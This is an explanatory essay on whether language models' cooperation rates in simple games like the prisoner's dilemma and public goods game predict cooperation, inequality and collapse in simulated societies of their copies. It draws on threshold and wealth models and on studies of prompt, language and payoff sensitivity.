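# Do language models' tendencies in simple games predict what simulated societies of them do?

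## Dispositions, populations and what it means to predict one from the other

Researchers can have a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play a simple game by describing the rules in text and asking for a move. Economists and computer scientists use such games to measure how a model tends to act when cooperating with another player means giving something up. In separate work, researchers run simulated societies in which many copies of a model draw on the same resources for many rounds. Researchers have not settled whether a model's behavior in the simple games predicts what a simulated society of its copies will do.

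Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in ten games about cooperation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cooperative option 71.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, 1.5 per cent of the time. It is hard to predict from these results whether a hundred copies of Claude Opus 4.6 sharing a fishery would leave enough fish to breed, or whether a few copies would end up with most of the catch. The model played only against fixed strategies written in code, with one trial per setting, and never against a copy of itself.

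An agent is a language model that a researcher prompts to act repeatedly in a game or simulation, usually with some memory of past rounds. A disposition is an agent's measured tendency in a small game. A population outcome is something measured for the whole group, such as whether a simulated fishery survives.

### How a language model plays

Affonso builds each prompt from three blocks. The first gives the rules, with the payoffs in words and usually the fact that there will be ten rounds with the same player. The second is a history of what both players did and earned in every earlier round, and the third is a request for a choice. A program searches the reply for an option's label, works out the payoffs and adds a line to the history. The options have neutral labels such as J and F, because a word like "cooperate" might hint at the approved answer.

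The model keeps nothing from one round to the next except what the history block contains, so the experimenter decides how much it remembers. That choice can greatly change how often a model cooperates, so a disposition depends on the prompt as well as the model. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) play each other for up to 500 rounds, and varied the visible history from nothing to the last 80 rounds. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1 per cent of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it was shown two past rounds and in 20.6 per cent when it was shown 80. But in 10 of the 28 pairings of model and game, cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or more whatever the length of the history.

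Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, ask a model once for a strategy in plain language, have the same model turn it into code, and let the code play. This takes less computation, which makes groups of 256 practical, but each player is a fixed program that can react only in ways its code provides for.

### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Affonso uses in the standard version (the row player's comes first), the game looks like this:

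| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects), but each gets 1 if both defect and 3 if both cooperate. A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

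When the game is repeated, cooperating can earn more than defecting. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. Over ten rounds against such a player, a constant cooperator earns 30 points and a constant defector only 14 (5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine). Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 32, so players who know when the game ends have a reason to defect in the last round. If both expect that, they have a reason to defect one round earlier, and so on back to the start.

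A coordination game lacks this temptation. In the stag hunt, two hunters who both go for the stag get 4 each, and two who both go for a hare get 2 each. If they split, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Hunting stag is the best reply to a partner who hunts stag, so the only obstacle is doubt about what the partner will do. With these numbers, a hunter does better on average by going for the stag only if the probability that the partner does the same is above two thirds.

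The public goods game is a social dilemma for a group. Each member keeps a token or contributes it, and the experimenter multiplies the contributions and shares them equally among all members, including those who contributed nothing. Willis and colleagues double the contributions. In a group of four, a contributor gets back only half a token for each token contributed, so each member does better by keeping theirs, although everyone ends up with two tokens if all contribute and only one if nobody does. In a group of 256, the contributor gets back less than a hundredth of a token. The same rules therefore give each member less incentive to contribute in a larger group, which is one reason for caution about applying a result from a small group to a large one.

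A common-pool resource is a shared stock, such as fish, that each agent can harvest and that overuse destroys. In the version by Willis and colleagues, each of $n$ agents takes either a restrained share of the current stock, $1/2n$, or double that. The remaining stock $S'$ then regrows to $S' + 2S'(1 - S'/k)$, up to the capacity $k$. If everybody takes the restrained share, half the stock remains and it recovers in full, but if everybody takes the double share, no stock is left to regrow.

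If the same proportion of agents shows restraint in every round, the formula puts the tipping point at two thirds. At 80 per cent restraint the stock settles at about 62 per cent of capacity, and at 70 per cent restraint it settles at about 20 per cent. At 60 per cent restraint it falls to about 4 per cent of capacity within twenty rounds. By this calculation, a hundred copies of Claude Opus 4.6, at 71.5 per cent, would barely sustain the stock. But the calculation assumes that a rate pooled over other games carries over to this one, and that agents harvest without regard to the state of the stock. The second assumption looks wrong for the strategies that Willis and colleagues collected from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, which seemed to depend mostly on how much stock was left and less on what the other players had done.

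### Simulated societies

Researchers were simulating societies on computers before language models existed. *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (Gao, Lan and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent-based simulation as having agents, an environment that supplies and limits them, and interactions among the agents and with the environment. The researcher specifies how individuals behave and watches what the group does. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) lists as classics Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell's Sugarscape from 1996, and Robert Axelrod's 1997 model of how culture spreads. Schelling's model is the standard example of why researchers need to run these simulations. In it, households that would be content in a mixed neighbourhood, and move only when too few neighbours resemble them, can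 still sort themselves into separate districts.

*Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (Lu, Aleta and colleagues, 2024) reviews the newer kind of simulation, in which a language model replaces the written rule. The program sends the model a description of the agent's situation and carries out the reply. One early example placed 25 agents in a virtual town called Smallville. By 2024 and 2025, researchers were proposing platforms for thousands or even millions of agents, according to *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026). GovSim, in which a group of agents shares a fishery, is also a simulation of this kind.

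Schelling knew the rule his households followed because he had written it, but nobody writes the rule by which a language model decides how much to fish. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) addresses this by running a second simulation alongside the first, with explicit numerical preferences in place of the language model. Every agent in a run has the same preferences, so the cause of the group's outcome is known. The other approach is to measure the model's behaviour in small games and hope that the measurements can substitute for the missing rule. The cleanest test of whether they can is a homogeneous population, in which every agent runs on the same model.

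Two of the three population outcomes that matter most for the test are the group's cooperation rate and its inequality, which is usually measured with the Gini coefficient. The coefficient is the sum of the differences between the holdings of every pair of agents, divided by the number of agents times their total holdings. If four agents play the doubled public goods game for ten rounds and the same two contribute every time, the contributors earn 1 per round and the free riders 2, so they finish with 10, 10, 20 and 20. Four of the six pairs differ by 10, so the differences add up to 40 and the coefficient is 40 / (4 × 60), or about 0.17. A value of 0 means that all agents hold the same amount. If one of the four agents held everything, the value would be 0.75, and in a large group it would be nearly 1.

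If the four instead take turns, with two contributing in each round, half of all moves are still contributions, but everyone finishes with 15 and the Gini coefficient is 0. Even an exact measurement of the cooperation rate therefore couldn't distinguish the two societies.

The remaining outcome is collapse, in which a simulated society ends because its resource is exhausted or its agents have all died. Studies set different thresholds for collapse, so taking the same share of a resource can count as collapse in one study but not in another. In the game by Willis and colleagues, the stock must reach zero, while in the commons game that Affonso uses, the resource collapses as soon as the players together take more than 70 of its 100 units.

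### Average rate and response rule

Most published dispositions are averages. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) gives the usual formula for a cooperation rate,

$$p_c = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} \mathbb{I}(\text{action}_i = \text{cooperate}),$$

which is the number of cooperative moves divided by the number of rounds $r$. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) treats several other traits in the same way, for example risk appetite, which it measures as the fraction of rounds of the game of chicken in which a model dares instead of swerving. A disposition in this form, a single number, is an average rate.

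A response rule is the probability of each action given what the agent remembers. Its simplest version for the prisoner's dilemma has two numbers, the probability of cooperating after the opponent cooperated and the probability of cooperating after the opponent defected. Affonso reports both kinds of measurement, and two of the 25 models show how far they can diverge:

| Model | Average rate | After cooperation | After defection |
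|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| Ministral 14B | 37.5% | 48.3% | 24.1% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral's Ministral 14B have nearly the same average cooperation rate, but Haiku responds strongly to whether its opponent cooperates or defects, while Ministral responds mildly. Their averages were similar because the opponents in this experiment happened to cooperate about half the time. If the opponents cooperated nine times in ten, the models' response rules would put Haiku at about 62 per cent cooperation and Ministral at about 46. If the opponents defected nine times in ten, the order would reverse, with Haiku at about 11 per cent and Ministral at about 27.

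In a homogeneous population, each agent responds to copies of itself, which respond by the same rule. The theory of how to get from pairs to populations starts with this feedback.

Two numbers are still a crude summary. Affonso pools them over ten games and many opponents, so each blends several rules. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates four probabilities of cooperation per model, one for each combination of the two players' last moves. In its tournament between language models, the OpenAI agent and the Gemini agent (Gemini is Google's family of models) each cooperated more than 99 per cent of the time after a round of mutual cooperation, so an observer could not tell them apart in a match without defections. After cooperating while the opponent defected, the OpenAI agent cooperated again 47 per cent of the time and the Gemini agent 9 per cent.

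The response rule can also depend on the round number. In Affonso's data, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1 per cent of ninth rounds and in none of the tenth. In a simulated society, the rule can also depend on the level of the stock, the agent's own wealth and its neighbours' messages. These have no counterpart in a two-player game, so a response rule from such a game doesn't show how the agent would react to them.

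### What "predict" can mean

Suppose model A cooperates more than model B in the prisoner's dilemma, and societies of A last longer than societies of B. Then the game has ranked the models correctly. That ranking may be all a developer needs to choose between them, even if the game doesn't indicate how long either society will last. Willis and colleagues aim for roughly this. They present their results as indications of risk and of differences between models, not as precise predictions.

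Predicting the size of an outcome is more demanding than predicting a ranking. The forecaster must give a figure in advance, such as a stock at 60 per cent of capacity after twenty rounds or a Gini coefficient of 0.2, and the error is the difference between that figure and the outcome. A ranking can be right while every figure is badly off, for instance if all the societies collapse in the expected order but much sooner than predicted from the pair games.

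Identifying the mechanism means finding the part of the agents' behaviour that produces the outcome. Two populations might both keep their fishery full, one because its agents watch the stock and the other because its agents copy neighbours who happened to start out with restraint. The forecasts for both would be identical, but hiding the stock level from the agents would endanger only the first population. Gao and colleagues draw a similar distinction between explaining a system and predicting it, and observe that machine-learning models tend to be better at prediction and harder to interpret. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) shows this gap in language models, comparing nine open-weight models with people playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas on the same networks. The model it selected reproduced the early fall and later levelling-off of the human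 group's cooperation, but its individual agents did not behave like the human players.

### Who needs the answer

Developers mostly test their models one at a time, and these tests are cheap. Affonso's 51,906 trials cost 1,950 dollars, less than four cents each. If such trials ranked societies reliably, a company could screen a new model for group behaviour before release at almost no expense. Such screening could be useful in the situation Willis and colleagues describe, where AI assistants working for different users share one online service. Each gains by using the service more, but all get slower answers if they all do, as in the fishery. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that the dangers of interacting systems differ from those of single ones and that researchers have neglected them. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) goes further,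 arguing that safety tests of single agents cannot predict collusion or cascading failures. That may well be true of those hazards, but whether single-agent tests can predict cooperation, inequality and collapse still needs testing, and the answer could differ among the three.

Social scientists want to know how individual decisions add up to price swings, segregated cities or polarised opinion, and language-model agents could allow experiments that nobody could run on people. For this purpose, a simulation that matches the overall outcome is of little use if its individuals respond to circumstances in the opposite direction from real people. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports an example from games of 100 rounds. The models generally cooperated more than the human comparison group. People cooperated more when they kept the same opponent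 than when opponents changed, while the models, taken together, cooperated slightly less. The comparison is descriptive, since the data did not meet the assumptions of the statistical tests considered. If the difference holds up, scaling the models' cooperation down to the human average would not correct how they respond to keeping the same opponent.

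## What theory says about going from pairs to populations

A language model's average rate of cooperation in a small game can differ from the rate in a society of its copies. The simplest forecast assumes that the two are the same, so if a model cooperates in half of its rounds with one partner, half of all moves in the society should be cooperative too. Well before language models existed, sociologists, biologists and physicists knew how this assumption can fail, and their theoretical models are small enough to work through by hand.

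### Agents that react to their last partner

Suppose the members of a large population pair up at random in every round of a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent remembers only what its last partner did and treats its new partner accordingly. Biologists call this generalized reciprocity, which *Evolution of cooperation in networked heterogeneous fluctuating environments* (2019) sums up as "help anyone if helped by someone". A type A agent, a reciprocator, cooperates with probability 0.95 if its last partner cooperated and 0.05 if its last partner defected. A type B agent, a coin-flipper, cooperates with probability 0.5 either way.

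Both types cooperate half the time in the long run when they play against their own type. A reciprocator also cooperates half the time against an opponent that plays at random. If an experimenter reported only average cooperation rates, the two types would look identical.

Now let only a share $s$ of the population be reactive agents of one type, while the rest always defect. Write $p$ and $q$ for the probabilities of cooperating after cooperation and after defection, and $y$ for the long-run cooperation rate of the reactive agents. An agent's last partner cooperated only if that partner was reactive and also chose to cooperate, which has probability $sy$. So

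$$y = p \cdot sy + q(1 - sy), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad y = \frac{q}{1 - s(p - q)}.$$

This prediction is a mean-field calculation, in which each agent responds to the population's average state instead of to particular partners. Researchers have also made such calculations using responses measured in language models.

With no defectors, the formula gives reciprocators a cooperation rate of 0.05/0.10, or 50 per cent. With 20 per cent defectors, it gives 0.05/0.28, or about 18 per cent. Coin-flippers stay at 50 per cent because their $p - q$ is zero. If that 20 per cent always cooperate instead, the probability that the last partner cooperated is $0.2 + 0.8y$, and the reciprocators' rate rises to 0.23/0.28, or about 82 per cent. Coin-flippers therefore cooperate nearly three times as often as reciprocators in the population with defectors, and much less often in the one with unconditional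 cooperators, although both types started with the same average rate.

The fall to 18 per cent is much larger than the direct effect of meeting defectors. When the defectors arrive, the share of partners who cooperate drops from 50 to 40 per cent, which lowers the reciprocators' own cooperation rate to 41 per cent. Because reciprocators are also each other's partners, only 33 per cent of partners cooperate in the next round, and the reciprocators' rate drops to about 35 per cent, then 30, and so on.

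If the pairs never change, cooperation stops falling after the first step. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, call $p - q$ an agent's degree of reciprocity, and use the fact that in a lasting pair one player's cooperation rate equals its $q$ plus its degree of reciprocity times the other player's rate. Four out of five reciprocators would have another reciprocator as their permanent partner and keep cooperating 50 per cent of the time, while the fifth would have a defector and cooperate 5 per cent of the time. The reciprocators' average is 41 per cent, against 18 per cent with changing partners, so predicting the outcome requires knowing who meets whom as well as the complete response rule.

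The length of the game matters too. If every agent in a population of reciprocators cooperates in the first round, the cooperation rate falls slowly towards 50 per cent, because the remaining gap shrinks by a tenth each round. The average over the first ten rounds is about 83 per cent. Many experiments with language models, including Affonso's, stop after ten rounds.

A low cooperation rate isn't always bad for the agents. With the payoffs Affonso uses (5, 3, 1 and 0), a defector in a group of reciprocators earns about 0.2 points per round more than they do, compared with 0.7 more in a group of coin-flippers. This fits earlier research, cited in *Evolution of cooperation in networked heterogeneous fluctuating environments*, in which generalized reciprocity protects agents from exploitation by unconditional defectors. But the reciprocators also stop cooperating with each other, so they earn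 less than the coin-flippers do. When players can imitate each other's strategies, generalized reciprocity often undermines cooperation and leads to widespread defection, according to *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024).

### Thresholds

The reciprocators' cooperation rate changes smoothly as the share of defectors grows. In other populations, a tiny change in the members can change the outcome completely. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, studied decisions that become more attractive as more people make them, using riots as his main example. A person's threshold is the share of the crowd that must join before that person does.

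Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, one with threshold 0, one with threshold 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. This is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the window would still break, but nobody would be willing to be the second rioter. The riot would end with one participant, even though the average threshold would have risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

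Let $F(x)$ be the share of people whose threshold is at most $x$. If a share $r(t)$ of the crowd is rioting now, the share in the next period is

$$r(t+1) = F[r(t)],$$

and the riot stops growing when $F(r) = r$. Granovetter applied this to crowds of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve around 25, and varied only the spread. As the standard deviation rose to about 12.2, the final number of rioters crept up to about six. Just beyond that point it jumped to nearly 100, with the average threshold still at 25.

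A crowd with a lower average threshold can even produce less collective action than one with a higher average. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, describe a group in which everyone has a threshold of one. Each person is willing to act once someone else does, but nobody goes first, so nobody acts. In Granovetter's original crowd, the average threshold is 49.5 and everyone riots. Copies of one model that strictly followed the same fixed threshold would be like the first group, since they would all wait for the same signal.

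But language models usually choose with some randomness, and Macy and Evtushenko found that randomness can make a group's outcome more predictable. In their version, a member's probability of joining rises smoothly as participation approaches and passes the member's threshold, with an average error rate of about 3 per cent, and members can also drop out again. They drew thresholds for 100 crowds of 100 people from a bell curve with Granovetter's critical spread. Without errors, a quarter of the crowds reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. With errors, participation reached 100 per cent within about 25 rounds, because sooner or later somebody joined by mistake and raised participation to the next member's threshold.

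This worked much less well in groups of ten, where outcomes after 100 rounds were almost as scattered as they were without errors. Small groups have fewer chances for a helpful mistake and larger gaps between thresholds. In groups less interested in acting, errors sometimes started a cascade that would otherwise have failed, which made the outcome harder to forecast. In the case where randomness helped most, everybody eventually took part, although the average member wanted to see a quarter of the crowd join first. A forecaster would need to know both the thresholds and the error rate to predict that.

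*Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (Fontanari, 2026) shows how group size affects these jumps. For one family of threshold distributions in an infinitely large crowd with a single instigator, everybody joins if the average threshold is slightly below 50 per cent, and almost nobody joins if it is slightly above. In a finite crowd, the jump becomes a steep slope. The range of average thresholds it covers is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, so a group a hundred times as large has a range one-tenth as wide. A small difference between two models could therefore matter much more in a society of a thousand agents than in one of ten.

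Sometimes the same agents can end up in either of two states. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* credits Schelling with the finding that such populations may have several equilibria. The stag hunt described earlier is a simple case, with a tipping point at two thirds. If hunters expect the last round's behaviour to continue, the same population moves to 100 per cent stag hunters when it starts with 70 per cent, and to zero when it starts with 60 per cent.

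Differences among agents can also matter when they learn. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents that start with random response rules and keep adjusting them in whatever direction most improves their own payoff. A population whose agents all learned at a rate of 0.2 ended in unconditional defection. When the rates instead varied between 0.01 and 0.39 around the same average, the agents ended up always returning cooperation and forgiving about half of all defections. The slow learners stayed willing to return cooperation long enough for the others to find it profitable. A homogeneous population of language models might lack this variety, although they may not learn this way.

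### Why a group game is not a larger pair game

In a public goods game, the incentive to contribute shrinks as the group grows, because each token returns $m/n$ to its giver, where $m$ is the multiplier and $n$ is the number of members. The giver loses $1 - m/n$, while the group as a whole gains $m - 1$.

Adding players to a public goods game changes the giver's loss from contributing, the group's gain, or both. With two players and a multiplier of 1.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which each token contributed returns 0.75 to the giver, a loss of 0.25. With ten players and the same multiplier, it returns only 0.15, a loss of 0.85. If a model contributes half the time in the first game, we can't infer how often it would contribute in the second. Raising the multiplier to 7.5 would keep the giver's loss at 0.25, but each token would then bring the group a net gain of 6.5 tokens instead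 of 0.5.

Reciprocity is also harder to direct at a single member of a group. An agent that stops contributing in order to punish one free rider also punishes everyone who did contribute. *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* notes that reciprocation is harder in games with many players, and that collective action is harder to achieve in larger groups.

A response rule measured in pairs doesn't specify what to do in a group. Suppose that reciprocators with $p = 0.95$ and $q = 0.05$ play in groups of ten, with new groups in every round, and that seven of the other nine contributed last time. An agent could count that as cooperation, because most contributed, or as defection, because some did not. Agents of either kind would behave identically in a two-player test. If the agents go by the majority, a population that starts with a contribution rate of 95 per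 cent stays there. If they count only a full set of contributions as cooperation, the chance that all nine others contributed is $0.95^9$, or 63 per cent, so the rate falls to about 62 per cent in the next round and 6 per cent in the one after, and then stays near 5 per cent.

Extra players can also create outcomes that have no counterpart in a pair. Suppose that two partners can each pay 3 towards something that is worth 10 to each of them, but only if both pay. Paying is worthwhile if the chance that the other pays is above 30 per cent, so there is a single tipping point. Now add a third player and let two payments suffice, with the benefit still going to everybody. A payment makes a difference only when exactly one of the other two players pays. If each pays with probability $x$, paying is worthwhile when

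$$10 \cdot 2x(1 - x) > 3,$$

that is, when $x$ lies between about 18 and 82 per cent. Below 18 per cent contributions die out. Above it, if agents move towards whichever choice earns more, the population settles at about 82 per cent payers, with the remainder taking a free ride.

Gokhale and Traulsen (2014), in *Evolutionary multiplayer games*, give the general rule for games with two options. With two players, at most one mixture of the options gives both options the same payoff. With $d$ players, there can be up to $d - 1$ such mixtures, and each can be either a tipping point or a stable state. Cooperation therefore does not always simply decline as groups grow. *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* finds that shrinking a group until every member is needed can help cooperation, because the game then becomes a stag hunt. Enlarging a group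 while keeping the required number of contributors fixed does not help in the same way.

### Inequality among identical agents

A simulated society can end up with a few rich agents and many poor ones even if the model is not greedy and no copy plays better than another. *The Kinetics of Wealth and the Origin of the Pareto Law* (Boghosian, 2012) analyses the yard-sale model, in which agents differ only in how much they own. Two agents meet at random, and a fair coin decides which one wins. The stake is a fixed fraction of the poorer agent's wealth, so nobody can lose everything in one bet.

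Suppose the poorer agent has 100 and each bet is 20 per cent of its current wealth. If it wins and then loses, it goes to 120 and then to 96. If it loses and then wins, it goes to 80 and then to 96. Two wins leave it with 144, and two losses leave it with 64. The average over these four equally likely sequences is 100, so the bets are fair, but the agent ends up with less than it started with in three of the four.

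The shortfall compounds over many bets. An agent that starts with 100, remains the poorer party and wins 50 of 100 bets finishes with about 13. It needs 56 wins to come out ahead. Its losses go to richer agents, so in the long run almost all agents' wealth approaches zero and a vanishing fraction of the population holds nearly everything, even if all agents started equal. Boghosian finds that a tax that redistributes wealth stops this process and produces a stable distribution.

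The agents' willingness to take risks mostly affects how quickly wealth concentrates. One win and one loss turn 100 into 96 at a stake of 20 per cent but into 99 at 10 per cent, so wealth concentrates about a quarter as fast at the lower stake. If two models chose their own stakes, the more cautious model's society would have a lower Gini coefficient after 100 rounds, but both societies would be heading for the same extreme inequality. A difference in inequality between two models could therefore reflect how early the researcher stopped the run.

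Boghosian conjectures that the same equation roughly describes more complex simulated economies such as Sugarscape, in which agents move around a grid and gather sugar from two mountains. In *Agent-Based Models in Social Physics*, Quang, Jung and colleagues (2018) report that Sugarscape agents who start equal become unequal as a few settle near the peaks. Inequality persists when researchers change how fast the agents consume sugar or how much they start with, and Quang and colleagues conclude that it comes from the agents' interaction. But these changes did not alter the rule agents use to choose where to move, so a different rule might still spread the sugar more evenly.

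A useful check on simulated societies of language models is to run the same rules with agents that choose at random. If the random agents end up with a Gini coefficient of 0.6, then the same coefficient among language models is no evidence of greed.

### Many rules, one outcome

It is no safer to reason from a society back to its members. Granovetter warned that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". His two crowds share 99 of their 100 members, but a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching one troublemaker.

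The formula for reactive agents shows that many different rules can produce the same cooperation rate. In a population with no outsiders, the long-run rate is 50 per cent whenever $p + q = 1$. This is true of reciprocators ($p = 0.95$, $q = 0.05$), coin-flippers ($p = q = 0.5$) and contrarians ($p = 0.05$, $q = 0.95$), who usually defect after cooperation and cooperate after defection. An observer who recorded only the long-run rate could not tell a population that rewards cooperation from one that punishes it.

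Adding outsiders who defect would distinguish the three groups. With 20 per cent defectors, cooperation falls to 18 per cent among reciprocators, stays at 50 per cent among coin-flippers, and rises to about 55 per cent among contrarians. A single round in which everybody defects would also distinguish them. Coin-flippers return to 50 per cent cooperation in the next round, reciprocators need about seven rounds to get halfway back, and contrarians jump to 95 per cent and then drop to about 10 per cent.

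The same problem affects simulations meant to reproduce human groups, such as the comparison of nine open-weight models with people mentioned earlier. A match with the human cooperation curve is evidence that the simulation can reproduce the curve under those conditions, but only weak evidence about what would happen under different conditions.

### When the average carries over

In most of these examples, a forecaster who knows the response rules, the mix of agents and the rules of the game can still work out the outcome with a short calculation. An average rate is enough only under narrower conditions.

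A group's behaviour is easiest to predict when its members ignore what the others do. The group's cooperation rate is then the average of its members' rates, apart from chance variation. If 100 agents each decide by coin flip whether to cooperate, the share of cooperative moves in a round will usually be within about five percentage points of 50 per cent. With 10,000 agents, it will usually be within about half a point.

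Weak feedback does little harm. The agents in each row below cooperate half the time among their own kind, and only the strength of their reaction differs:

| After cooperation | After defection | Rate among their own kind | Rate with 20% defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 50% | 48% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 50% | 42% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 50% | 28% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 50% | 18% |

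The average rate is a good forecast for agents in the second row, even in mixed groups, but it is almost useless for those in the last row.

The response must also be free of thresholds. Fontanari uses a standard criterion, the slope of the curve that links participation in one round to participation in the next. At a point where participation holds steady, small disturbances die away if the slope is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. For the reactive agents with random partners, the slope is $p - q$, which is below 1 unless an agent copies its last partner perfectly. In populations with thresholds, the slope can exceed 1 over part of the range, and there a change of one person in a hundred can decide the outcome.

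Even a correct forecast of the cooperation rate may not be enough to predict collapse or inequality. The fishery of Willis and colleagues has its tipping point at two thirds restraint, so models at 65 and 70 per cent could look almost the same in a small game but differ in whether the fishery collapses. Inequality also depends on how the rules let gains accumulate, which the average cooperation rate does not show.

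Strong feedback also magnifies measurement errors. Suppose a test estimates an agent's probability of cooperating after cooperation at 0.95 when the true value is 0.97, and correctly estimates its probability of cooperating after defection at 0.05. The forecast cooperation rate for a population of copies of this agent is 50 per cent, but the true rate is 62.5 per cent. For an agent with estimated probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, the same two-point error in the first probability changes the rate only from 50 to about 51 per cent.

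## How stable a model's measured disposition is

An error of two percentage points in one response probability can spoil the forecast for a population of strongly reciprocal agents. Prompt changes that shouldn't matter can move a model's cooperation rate by much more than two points.

Language models choose with some randomness, so two runs of the same test give slightly different rates by chance. Running more trials can reduce this error, but repeating one prompt a thousand times does not show how the model would respond to a different wording, language or set of payoffs. Affonso registered tests with different cover stories, goals and personalities but did not run them at scale, so the 25 cooperation rates all come from one style of prompt.

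### Language and personality

FAIRGAME is a program that has language models play repeated games. The experimenter specifies the payoffs, the number of rounds, the models and their personalities, and writes a prompt template for each language. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) used FAIRGAME to compare three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large) in English and Vietnamese.

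In one experiment, three copies of a model played a public goods game for ten rounds. Each agent contributed 10 units or nothing, and the program multiplied the total by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 before sharing it out. The prompt explained the rules with worked examples, told each agent to maximise its own payoff, and assigned it a personality with a line such as "You are selfish." The cooperation rates therefore measure how cooperative a model is when told to pursue its own gain, and may differ without that instruction.

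The personality line had a very large effect. With the selfish personality, GPT-4o never contributed, and Mistral Large and Claude 3.5 Haiku contributed about 1 and 2 per cent of the time. With the cooperative personality, language also mattered. GPT-4o showed the widest gap, contributing up to 29 percentage points more often in English than in Vietnamese, while Mistral Large contributed almost equally often in both. All three models generally contributed more when the multiplier was higher.

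Huynh and colleagues interpret Claude's 2 per cent as a cooperative tendency that survives instructions to be selfish, but a difference of two points with six to ten runs per condition is weak evidence for this. There is better evidence that the models differ in how strongly the language affects them, though the direction of the effect is uncertain. For the prisoner's dilemma, the paper's main text links Vietnamese prompts with frequent unconditional defection, while its appendix reports that they produced the most unconditional cooperation.

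### Stakes

A change of language may alter what a prompt means, so a model that behaves differently in another language isn't necessarily unstable. Rescaling a game's payoffs is a cleaner test. If the players care only about the payoffs, multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change their best moves, so game theory predicts the same behaviour.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this prediction with a prisoner's dilemma in which the numbers are penalties, so that lower is better:

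| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, 10 | 6, 6 |

In each game, two copies of a model played ten rounds, and the researchers multiplied every penalty by one of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. They combined these factors with five languages and with cooperative and selfish personas, for 10,000 games in all. The table below gives each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates over the ten factors. It also gives the model's cooperation rate with the cooperative persona minus its rate with the selfish one, in percentage points, first for games in which no penalty exceeded 1 and then for games with larger stakes.

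| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Persona effect, small stakes | Persona effect, larger stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | −44 | −30 |

All five models changed their behaviour. Grok 4.20 was the least cooperative of the five at one factor and the most cooperative at another, so its place in the ranking depends on the units. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, however, cooperated more than Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3 at every factor. The five-model average moved by only 15 points, because some models became more cooperative as the stakes rose while others became less so.

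Qwen3 cooperated far more often when its prompt described it as selfish, and at small stakes so did every other model. The reason isn't clear from the data, but the models may sometimes treat the penalties as rewards. The game would then still be a prisoner's dilemma, but with the roles of the two moves swapped. The move that the researchers count as cooperation would earn more whatever the other player does (10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0), but both players would do better if both chose the move counted as defection (6 each instead of 2). A selfish agent would therefore "cooperate" and a cooperative one would "defect", as Qwen3 mostly did. Huynh and colleagues suspected a similar mistake when Claude 3.5 Haiku played for small stakes in Vietnamese. If the models did misread the penalties, their cooperation rates at small stakes depend more on how well they understood the game than on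 how willing they were to cooperate.

Within each model, the effect of the stakes was about twice as large in some languages as in others. Prompt wording may explain part of this difference, since the Arabic and Chinese prompts described penalties but included an instruction to maximise a reward.

### Versions of a model

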